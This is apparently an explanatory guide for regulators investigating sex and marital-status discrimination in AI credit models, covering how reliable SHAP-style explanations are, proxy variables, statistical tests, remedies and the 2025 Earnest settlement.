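A lender may answer a complaint by listing lawful reasons for each refusal, much as Goldman did in the Apple Card case. Such a list makes it less likely that the model scores sex directly, but any reason on it may be a stand-in for sex. In the two-input example, the lawful reason "length of credit history" accounts for 12 points of the 14-point gap between women and men.

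*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) proposes looking for stand-in variables in the explanation of a single decision. It uses "abductive" explanations, which are minimal sets of facts about an applicant that guarantee the model's decision whatever else is true of them. If every such set for a refused woman includes a surname mismatch on her older accounts, the refusal depended on something that mostly affects women. An investigator can do this for one complainant without data on thousands of applicants, but must already know which inputs are stand-ins.

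An input may also affect each applicant's score too little to appear among the four or so reasons on a refusal notice. Suppose 30 of a model's 40 inputs each lower the average woman's score by half a point more than the average man's. Together they produce a 15-point gap, but none of them is likely to be listed as a reason. If the most common reasons don't account for the gap in approvals, an investigator should suspect many small effects like these and calculate how much each of the 40 inputs contributes to the gap.

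*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) supports this approach. It compares explanations that best summarise a credit score on average with explanations that focus on the parts of the score where the lender's and the regulator's interests diverge. The second kind gave the best results for both the lender and the regulator. Restricting the lender to a very simple model worked less well, because it made predictions much less accurate and reduced disparate impact by only one percentage point.

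### The comparison group changes the answer

Feature attribution measures an applicant against a reference, and the refused woman's main reason depends on which one the software uses:

| Compared with | Points lost for history | Points lost for utilisation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 21 | 19 | History |
| Average man | 27 | 20 | History |
| Average woman | 15 | 18 | Utilisation |

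Women in this example have shorter histories than men, so measuring her against other women hides part of the disadvantage that a disparate impact complaint is about. Using a separate reference for each sex can also create a difference where none exists. A man with the same finances would also score 562, but he would lose 27 points for history when measured against the average man, while she would lose 15 when measured against the average woman. An investigator comparing explanations for women and men should therefore use one reference for everybody.

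The choice of reference often matters in more realistic models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit bureau records, so they knew each applicant's true risk. They compared refused applicants with two groups of people who had narrowly passed, a broad sample and those whose records the model treated as most similar. Switching between the groups changed the main reason for refusal for 32 percent of the refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less, since the true risk formula gave the same main reason as the model for 93 percent.

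In one case, chosen to illustrate a large change in the explanation, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of the available card limit. When the applicant was compared with the broad sample, which also averaged 53 percent utilisation, late payments were the main reason. When the comparison was with similar applicants, who all had late payments too but averaged only 27 percent utilisation, card debt became the main reason. Compared with the broad sample, even the applicant's 24-year credit history counted as a disadvantage, because the simulation deliberately treated people with short histories as safer when they used much of their credit.

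Neither comparison is wrong, and US rules let the lender choose. If two of the lender's documents give different main reasons for the same refusal, the investigator should ask which comparison each document used. It also makes sense to recalculate the reasons using at least two comparisons and see which reasons stay near the top.

### Overlapping inputs split the credit

Suppose the lender replaces "years of credit history" with two inputs that always have the same value, such as the age of the oldest account and the age of the credit file. The model could put all 3 points per year on one input or 1.5 points on each, and every applicant would get the same score as before. But with an even split, the refused woman loses 10.5 points for each history input and 19 for utilisation. Utilisation is now the main reason for her refusal, although her score and the lender's decision have not changed.

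Overlapping inputs can hide the source of a gap in the same way. If four inputs all measure credit history, credit history's 12-point contribution to the gap between women and men could appear as four contributions of 3 points, and an investigator might dismiss each as minor.

Testing inputs one at a time can make the problem worse. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a record with two identical indicators of a late payment. Once a lender knows one, the other adds nothing, so each looks useless when tested alone, even though the late payment is informative. If two inputs predict default only in combination, the test can instead count the same information once for each input, making the total twice as large as it should be.

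A warning sign is a cluster of related inputs with moderate contributions, or one input whose contribution jumps when the developers remove another. The remedy is to group related inputs before calculating their contributions. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card balance, card limit and utilisation as a single block, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, and changing one alone would produce figures no borrower could have. An investigator could report one figure for all inputs that measure length of credit history. The group shouldn't be so broad that nobody can tell which input the lender might replace.

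### Repeated runs and rival tools disagree

SHAP often takes its reference values from a random sample of other applicants, so running it again with a new sample can change the reasons it gives for a decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it five times for each person, with the same model and personal data and a reference sample of 100 people. In their opening example, a model rejects a German loan application. One run lists loan amount, existing credit lines and loan length as the top three reasons, and another lists savings, checking account and credit history.

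This example is more extreme than most. With the same kind of neural network on the German data, the leading input stayed the same in about 96 percent of runs. On a larger set of credit records, however, two runs had different leading inputs 43 percent of the time, and a better method of choosing the sample only reduced this to 32 percent. The contributions hardly changed between runs, but some were probably so close in size that a small change reordered them. The model's confidence in a prediction did not reliably show whether the explanation was stable, since some very confident predictions had unstable explanations.

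A lender can make its explanations repeatable without making them more faithful. When Hwang and colleagues condensed the reference data into typical profiles, repeated runs produced much more similar explanations. But on the larger credit dataset, 78 to 90 percent of these explanations, depending on the model, had noticeably different top three factors from those based on the full data.

Other tools, such as LIME, have similar problems. LIME explains a decision by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one applicant. In *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020), Visani, Bagli and colleagues ran it ten times on a credit model and got consistent explanations with good settings but inconsistent ones with poor settings.

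An investigator should ask for the tool's settings and rerun it with several samples. If history ranks first for the refused woman in 58 of 100 runs and utilisation in the other 42, the investigator should conclude that both mattered about equally. For models built from decision trees, exact versions of SHAP avoid much of this randomness, although the result still depends on the reference.

### Explaining a copy or the wrong version

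Some tools explain a simplified copy of the lender's model, and a copy can be very accurate overall but still miss a gap in approval rates between men and women. In the earlier credit card example, 18,000 people applied, and the lender would have approved 480 more women if it had approved them at the men's rate. A copy that approved those 480 women but otherwise matched the lender would agree with it on 97 percent of decisions and show no gap. The investigator should check how often the copy disagrees with the lender's model for women and men separately, especially near the cut-off.

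If a lender withholds its score, as an online lender did from Coots and colleagues, a copy of the model may be the only option. The investigator should then check the copy's results against the real model's outputs, such as interest rates.

Explanations can also mislead when a model has been retrained, because the ranking of its inputs can change even if the data do not. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers, changing only the random seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781, and the customer's credit limit was the most important input in 96 of them. But in the middle of the ranking, one input about repayment status in August 2005 ranged from 15th to 61st out of 79. A standard measure of agreement between the rankings was 0.98 out of 1, so high overall agreement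 can hide large shifts in particular inputs.

These rankings are for whole models, and the reasons listed for a single applicant could be more or less stable. But a lender that has retrained its model since the complaint could easily give secondary reasons that played little part in the original decision. The usual sign is that rescoring the application produces a different score from the one in the log.

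### Inferring bias from different explanations

The January 2026 study by Navya and colleagues, which used the same Taiwanese data, shows how an investigator could find bias that may not exist. The researchers trained models in twelve configurations, combining two types of model, three ways of handling the shortage of defaulters in the data, and two sets of inputs. By the usual measures, the models looked fair, with adverse impact ratios as high as 0.99 and similar error rates for women and men. (The models' accuracy of 76 to 78 percent is less impressive than it looks, because about 78 percent of the customers did not default.)

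The researchers based their claim of hidden discrimination on differences between women's and men's SHAP values. Ignoring signs, they reported t-statistics (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 7.0 for age, 2.4 for education and 2.1 for marital status.

A simpler explanation is that the women and men in the data had different finances. In this dataset, 24.2 percent of men and 20.8 percent of women defaulted, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). Because SHAP values add up to the prediction, any model that captures this difference must give women and men different SHAP values on average, even if it never uses gender.

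The differences may also be tiny, because even a trivial difference produces a high t-statistic in a large sample. If the researchers used all 30,000 customers, a t-statistic of 7.0 means that women's and men's SHAP values for age differed by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and their values for marital status by about 0.02. The researchers also ran SHAP separately for women and men. If each run took its reference values from its own group, the references alone could have produced differences, as they did for the man and woman with identical finances.

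Differences in SHAP values can therefore suggest where to look for bias, but they don't prove it. For example, if age lowers women's scores more than men's, the investigator can check whether the model overstates the risk of women at the ages concerned. The study didn't report such a calibration check.

The study's more useful finding is that marital status, when included as an input, influenced predictions more than any financial input did. A US lender that scored marital status this way would violate Regulation B, regardless of its adverse impact ratio.

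The study also found that the credit limit carries information about gender, and Lin and Wang's results show how heavily models can rely on the limit. A credit limit comes from an earlier lending decision. If a bank once gave women lower limits than they deserved, a model that uses those limits could repeat the mistake. SHAP would correctly list the credit limit as a reason but wouldn't show that the limits were unfair, so the investigator would have to find out how the bank set them.

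### How people read explanations

Even an accurate explanation can make its readers less critical. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested this on 8,860 UK adults. Each participant judged five invented credit decisions, three of which were wrongful refusals, with the help of one of four kinds of explanation. The table shows how many challenged each wrongful refusal:

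| Explanation | Wrong data about the applicant | Too much weight on one fact | Relevant facts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the lender | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Only the inputs used, with their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| Inputs used, importance, averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The same, plus the exact decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

In a study by Belton and colleagues, nearly all participants noticed that the lender had recorded a debt collection account the applicant didn't have. Far fewer objected when the algorithm ignored an applicant's income of £280,000, and explanations of how the algorithm worked made participants less likely to object. The researchers suggest that people who see a rule may check whether the lender followed it rather than whether it makes sense. Participants who saw more of the algorithm's workings felt more confident about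 challenging a decision, although they judged decisions less accurately on average.

The experiment is limited because the researchers used their own simplified model to decide which refusals were wrong, the participants judged imaginary applicants, and none of the errors involved sex discrimination. Still, the results suggest that customers' complaints are much better at exposing wrong records than bad rules. A regulator shouldn't conclude that a rule is sound because few people have complained about it.

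*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help people notice gender bias. The 350 US participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that favoured men. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. Some participants saw the applicant's gender among the inputs, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college.

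Explanations that listed gender made participants more likely to call the model unfair, but those that listed only the university had no significant effect. In both cases, participants who saw explanations predicted on-time repayment for fewer women. This made their predictions more accurate, because the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid late more often. The experiment therefore shows that explanations increased agreement with a biased model, but it does not show that participants misjudged the women's risk.

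Telling participants about the bias and how stand-in variables work helped the groups that saw universities. Those who also received explanations became more likely to recognise the unfairness and predicted on-time repayment for more women. The participants were not trained investigators, but a regulator could reasonably take the same precaution by giving its staff the results of stand-in variable tests along with any list of reasons.

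### Checks before relying on an explanation

The CFPB reported in January 2025 that its examiners had told car lenders to test and validate how they choose the reasons in refusal notices, and that the lenders had supplied reports on this work. An investigator should ask for any such report but still check the model and data directly, because a model can be built to give innocent-looking explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that passing an audit based only on such explanations never certifies a system as fair.

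Before running any explanation tool, the investigator should confirm that the model reproduces the logged scores, including the refused woman's score of 562. Otherwise the explanation may describe a different model from the one used to score her. The contributions the tool assigns to the inputs should also add up to the difference between her score and the reference score.

Next, the investigator can change the inputs named in the explanation and rerun the model. Giving the woman 11 years of history should raise her score by 21 points, to 583. If the model has a 30-point penalty for combining a short history with high utilisation, the same change raises her score by 51 points, but SHAP attributes only 36 points to history because it is designed to divide the penalty between the two inputs. The mismatch shows that the inputs interact, so the investigator should change them together as well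 as separately.

The investigator needs to test the explanation tool on a case where the answer is known. One way is to make a copy of the model that subtracts 20 points for a surname mismatch. In an earlier example, a mismatch affected 40 percent of women and 5 percent of men, so the penalty adds 20 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 7 points to the gap in average scores. If the tool attributes only 2 of those points to the mismatch and the rest to other inputs, it could miss a similar penalty in the lender's real model.

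A factor that explains much of the gap in scores may not explain why the lender approves fewer women. If the tool identifies history as the main cause of the score gap, the investigator can check whether it also explains the approvals by giving every applicant the same history, as Hurlin and colleagues did with the inputs they suspected, and counting how many are approved. The gap in approvals may hardly change if few women are close enough to the cut-off for the points from history to matter.

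Finally, the investigator should compare the model's decision with what the lender did. If the model had approved the woman with a score of 600 but an underwriter had refused her, even a perfect explanation of her score would not explain the refusal.

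## Closing the case: findings and remedies

A test result becomes a finding only after the lender has had a chance to respond. Under the interagency procedures, examiners show the bank's management any openly discriminatory statement, every case in which a woman fared worse than a similar man, and any statistically significant difference in prices. They warn that the agency could conclude that the bank broke the law unless the bank has a legitimate explanation. The FDIC kept this step in its 2025 manual, and may find discrimination if the explanation isn't credible.

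### The lender's answer

FDIC examiners write down every answer the bank gives, with the date and the speaker's name. If a bank first says it rejected a woman's application because of her short job history, and a month later says it was because of her debts, the change counts against the bank's credibility.

Examiners may not supply a reason for the bank. If they notice an old bankruptcy in the woman's file that might have justified a refusal, it matters only if the bank clearly relied on it at the time. This is easier to check for an automated refusal, because examiners can rerun the model to see whether the bankruptcy lowered her score.

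Some banks reply that their staff treat everyone inconsistently. Examiners accept this if the bank can document that similar women received the favourable treatment about as often as men, and to a similar degree, but not if it claims without support that the differences are random.

A bank that charged women more on average has to identify specific differences in risk or cost between the men with the lowest rates and the women with the highest. Citing "cost factors" in general is not enough. If examiners verify a factor, they remove the loans it explains and recalculate the averages.

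When a lender attributes a gap in interest rates to another factor, an investigator should look for that factor in both groups, or add it to the regression and rerun the analysis on everyone. Suppose 500 men pay an average of 14.0 percent and 500 women pay 14.6 percent. The lender shows that 100 of the men pledged savings as security and pay only 12 percent. Excluding those men raises the men's average to 14.5 percent and shrinks the gap to 0.1 points. But 20 women also pledged savings and pay 12 percent. Excluding them too raises the women's average to 14.7 percent, so the gap among borrowers who didn't pledge savings is 0.2 points.

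### What "no evidence" means

An investigator who writes "we found no evidence of a gap" may have good data showing that women and men did about equally well, or too little data to tell. A confidence interval distinguishes the two. For a difference in approval rates, the 95 percent interval is approximately

$$(m - w) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n_m} + \frac{w(1-w)}{n_w}}$$

where $m$ and $w$ are the approval rates of men and women, and $n_m$ and $n_w$ are the numbers who applied. The last row of the table is the card lender from earlier sections.

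| Applicants | Men approved | Women approved | Interval for the gap, in points | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 men, 400 women | 60% | 57% | −3.8 to 9.8 | The evidence is too weak to tell |
| 10,000 men, 10,000 women | 60% | 59.5% | −0.9 to 1.9 | Approval rates were within 2 points of each other |
| 10,000 men, 8,000 women | 60% | 54% | 4.5 to 7.5 | Women had a lower approval rate |

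The first two intervals both include zero, so "no evidence of a gap" would be true of either lender. But the first lender's data are also compatible with a gap of nearly ten points. To say that approval rates were about equal, the investigator has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, here 2 points, and the whole interval has to fall within that limit. Even if the measured gap were zero, this would take about 4,600 applicants of each sex, so investigators could never report that approval rates were about equal at many small lenders.

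Estimating sex from names makes it even harder. If the estimates misclassify 5 percent of each group at random, correcting for the errors widens the second interval to between −1.0 and 2.1 points, so it no longer fits inside the limit.

Similar approval rates don't prove equal treatment, since women may have had stronger applications. To claim equal treatment, an investigator needs a confidence interval for the gap after adjusting for legitimate factors, which New York did not publish in the Apple Card case. The finding should also name the legal test, because a federal agency that now reports no violation of ECOA has not ruled out disparate impact.

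### Instruction, settlement or referral

If the bank explains everything the examiners questioned, they find no violation. Otherwise, they list the violations and ask their supervisors whether the agency should take enforcement action and whether it should refer the case to another department. The agency may simply instruct the bank to correct a limited problem, but it can negotiate a settlement or begin formal proceedings over a serious one.

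Under ECOA, as printed in the U.S. Code (2020), the bank regulators, the credit union regulator and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) must refer a lender to the Justice Department if they have reason to suspect a "pattern or practice" of refusing or discouraging applicants in violation of the Act's ban on discrimination. Congress added this duty in 1991, according to the CFPB. Referral is optional for other violations of the ban.

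A model that deducted points from every married applicant, and so caused many refusals, would very likely amount to a pattern, while one underwriter's unfair refusal of one woman normally would not. The statute's wording, "discouraging or denying applications", covers lower credit limits and higher prices less clearly, though agencies do refer pricing cases. If a bank regulator finds a likely violation that would also break the Fair Housing Act and doesn't refer it, the regulator must notify the Department of Housing and Urban Development and tell the applicant that she may have remedies under that Act.

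The Justice Department (2024) reported that it received 37 fair lending referrals in 2023 and returned 24 to the agencies without opening an investigation. It tends to return a case if the practice has stopped and is unlikely to recur, if the lender may have misunderstood a technical rule, or if the harm was slight or affected few people. It tends to keep cases that involve serious harm, that need a court to stop the practice or compensate people fully, or that could deter other lenders.

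Seven of the 37 cases involved sex or marital status, and the Justice Department returned all seven to the agency. Four concerned exceptions to normal prices and involved sex combined with race or other traits. The other three concerned gender in the pricing of loans secured by vehicles, marital status in underwriting, and a lender that wrongly required a spouse's signature. The Justice Department cites signature violations as an example of a technical mistake. The agency can still enforce the law itself after a case is returned.

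The CFPB sent 18 of those 37 referrals, but only four in 2024, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight*. The CFPB has since narrowed its priorities, and its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* describes a new focus on "direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination and identified victims". The statute still requires the CFPB to refer patterns of sex discrimination, but the agency is unlikely to find them if it isn't looking for them.

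### Putting things right for the applicant

A woman the lender wrongly refused may mainly want a new decision. The lender can correct the fault and rescore her original application to see whether she should have received the loan. Before lending, it needs to check her current finances, because they may have changed.

The obvious remedy for a borrower who paid too much is a refund and a lower rate on the remaining payments. If she paid 14.6 percent on a three-year, $10,000 loan and should have paid 14 percent, the excess comes to about $105 over the life of the loan. The losses of an applicant who was refused a loan are harder to calculate. They might include the extra interest she paid to another lender, but she would need records to show it.

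An applicant who sues and wins can recover her actual losses, punitive damages up to the limits in ECOA, and her legal costs. In setting punitive damages, the court considers how often and how persistently the lender broke the law, how many people it harmed, what resources it has, and how intentional the violations were. The Justice Department can also seek actual and punitive damages when it brings a case.

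Once a lender has admitted a violation, or a court or tribunal has found one, the U.S. Code allows an agency or applicant to obtain the lender's otherwise privileged self-test results, but only to set a penalty or remedy in that case. If the lender had asked applicants their sex for the self-test, those answers could help identify the women it owes money.

### Identifying the people harmed

Estimating gender from names can be accurate enough to measure a gap but still send some of the compensation to the wrong people. How much the lender checks should depend on the amount at stake. Suppose 450 borrowers have typical women's names, and 98 percent of people with those names are women. Paying each borrower $105 without checking would send a total of $945 to about nine men, which is probably less than the cost of checking everyone. For names like Leslie, the lender could write to borrowers and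 ask. It should also let people with typical men's names come forward, since some of them will be women. For marital status, the lender has little alternative to asking borrowers.

If staff charged a man more because his name made them think he was a woman, the lender owes him a refund too.

Sometimes the remedy doesn't depend on sex. In the earlier example of the surname check, the lender can rescore everyone whose older accounts were under another surname. If equal numbers of women and men applied, eight of every nine people affected would be women, but the men affected would benefit from the correction too.

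Victims are harder to identify when the only evidence is a gap in approvals. The card lender would have approved 480 more women at the men's rate, but it refused 3,680 women, and the gap doesn't show which 480 would have been approved. An agency could divide a fund among all 3,680, but most of the money would go to women the lender would have refused anyway. Rescoring the women with a corrected model would narrow the list, though a different corrected model might pick different women.

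Regulators have obtained compensation for groups whose membership lenders don't normally record. RATA Associates' *Justice Department Reaches Settlement Agreement with First United Bank* describes a $140,000 settlement for hundreds of Hispanic borrowers who allegedly paid more for unsecured loans. Lenders generally can't ask about ethnicity for such loans, so someone presumably had to infer it or ask the borrowers afterwards.

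### Changing the model: the Earnest settlement

Compensation does not help future applicants if the model stays the same. A regulator can make the lender remove an input, but other inputs may then reproduce its effect, so the lender also needs to retrain the model and repeat the tests on new applications. The Finnish tribunal barred Svea Ekonomi's practice and backed the order with a conditional fine. The monitor of Upstart's model recommended changes, but the company rejected some of them. A settlement can go further and impose continuing duties.

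In July 2025, Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. The state alleged discrimination based on race, national origin and immigration status, but most of the settlement's terms would work equally well in a case about sex discrimination.

The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and the lender Earnest, alleges failures by both the model and the staff. Earnest's refinancing model used the average default rate at an applicant's college until September 2017. Until June 2023, another rule automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card, before Earnest assessed whether they could repay.

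Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's decisions and prices, with no written policy on when to do so. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest then built a model for new student loans, partly to replicate its earlier decisions. According to the state, it never tested its models for disparate impact.

The reasons Earnest gave for refusals were also unreliable. Staff chose them from a menu that at times lacked some of the education inputs the model used, so they picked other reasons. Software later generated the reasons, but when it failed, an employee had to work out why the applicant was refused without being able to see how the model had produced that result.

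Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation. It agreed to pay $2.5 million to the state, which may use the money to compensate consumers but doesn't have to. It also agreed to stop using the college default rate, a ranking of schools and the green card rule. Other terms address how it runs its models:

| Duty | Use in a later investigation |
|---|---|
| Test models and automatic rejection rules for fair lending every year, and after events such as a model update | Shows when a problem began and what the company knew |
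| List every model's algorithm, training data, settings, dates of use and test results | Identifies the version that scored a complainant |
| Keep each application's inputs, prediction, outcome and price, and the repayment record of each loan | Lets an investigator rerun a decision and check calibration |
| Document decisions, including those by underwriters, and keep the records for four years | Covers well beyond the federal minimum of 25 months |
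| Use interpretable models and check that the reasons in each refusal notice are accurate | Makes it possible to compare the stated reasons with the real ones |

Earnest must also set up a team to oversee its algorithms and must let employees report suspected bias without retaliation. It has up to 11 months to review its own compliance, correct any problems and report to the attorney general. It must then report annually for three more years, and the state can demand the underlying data.

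These duties cover record-keeping in detail but leave the required results vague. The settlement sets no maximum gap between groups, does not specify how much accuracy Earnest must give up for a fairer model, and does not list the traits that the annual tests must cover. ECOA covers sex and marital status, so a careful company would include them, but a regulator settling a gender case should name them and state how the lender will identify women.

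The state based much of its case on ECOA and its own consumer protection law. It would have a harder time using ECOA against a similar unintended effect in a decision made after the July 2026 rule change, so it would have to rely more on state law.

*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) calls the settlement with Earnest a warning to other lenders. The settlement does not prevent applicants from suing Earnest themselves.

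How long such duties last can depend on who has the power to end them. The CFPB has terminated its own orders that relied on disparate impact. But *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's redlining deal* (Martinez, 2026) reported that the federal government tried to end a settlement with Lakeland Bank early and failed. Opponents had argued that the bank's new owner still had to pay out millions of dollars in mortgage subsidies. That case concerned redlining, in which lenders avoid neighbourhoods because of who lives there. The Earnest settlement can be changed only if both parties agree or a court orders it.

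### Recent cases about sex and marital status

No well-publicised US enforcement action from 2025 or 2026 appears to concern discrimination by sex or marital status in lending. Recent federal settlements under ECOA have concerned other traits. The developer Colony Ridge agreed to pay $68 million over allegations that it targeted Hispanic borrowers with predatory loans, according to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures $68M Settlement in Predatory Land Sales and Lending*. In May 2026 the department announced a $30 million settlement with PayPal over an investment programme that favoured Black- and minority-owned businesses (Justice Department, 2026).

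In an older case, Evolve Bank & Trust agreed to provide $1.3 million for borrowers to resolve Justice Department allegations that it discriminated by race, sex and national origin in pricing mortgages from at least 2014 through 2019.

The lack of recent public cases is weak evidence that lenders are treating women and married people fairly. Regulators settle many problems during confidential examinations, and the 2023 list of referrals did not name the lender in the vehicle-loan case about gender. Such complaints still arise outside the United States. In February 2026, Estonia's equality commissioner issued an opinion against using sex in credit scores.
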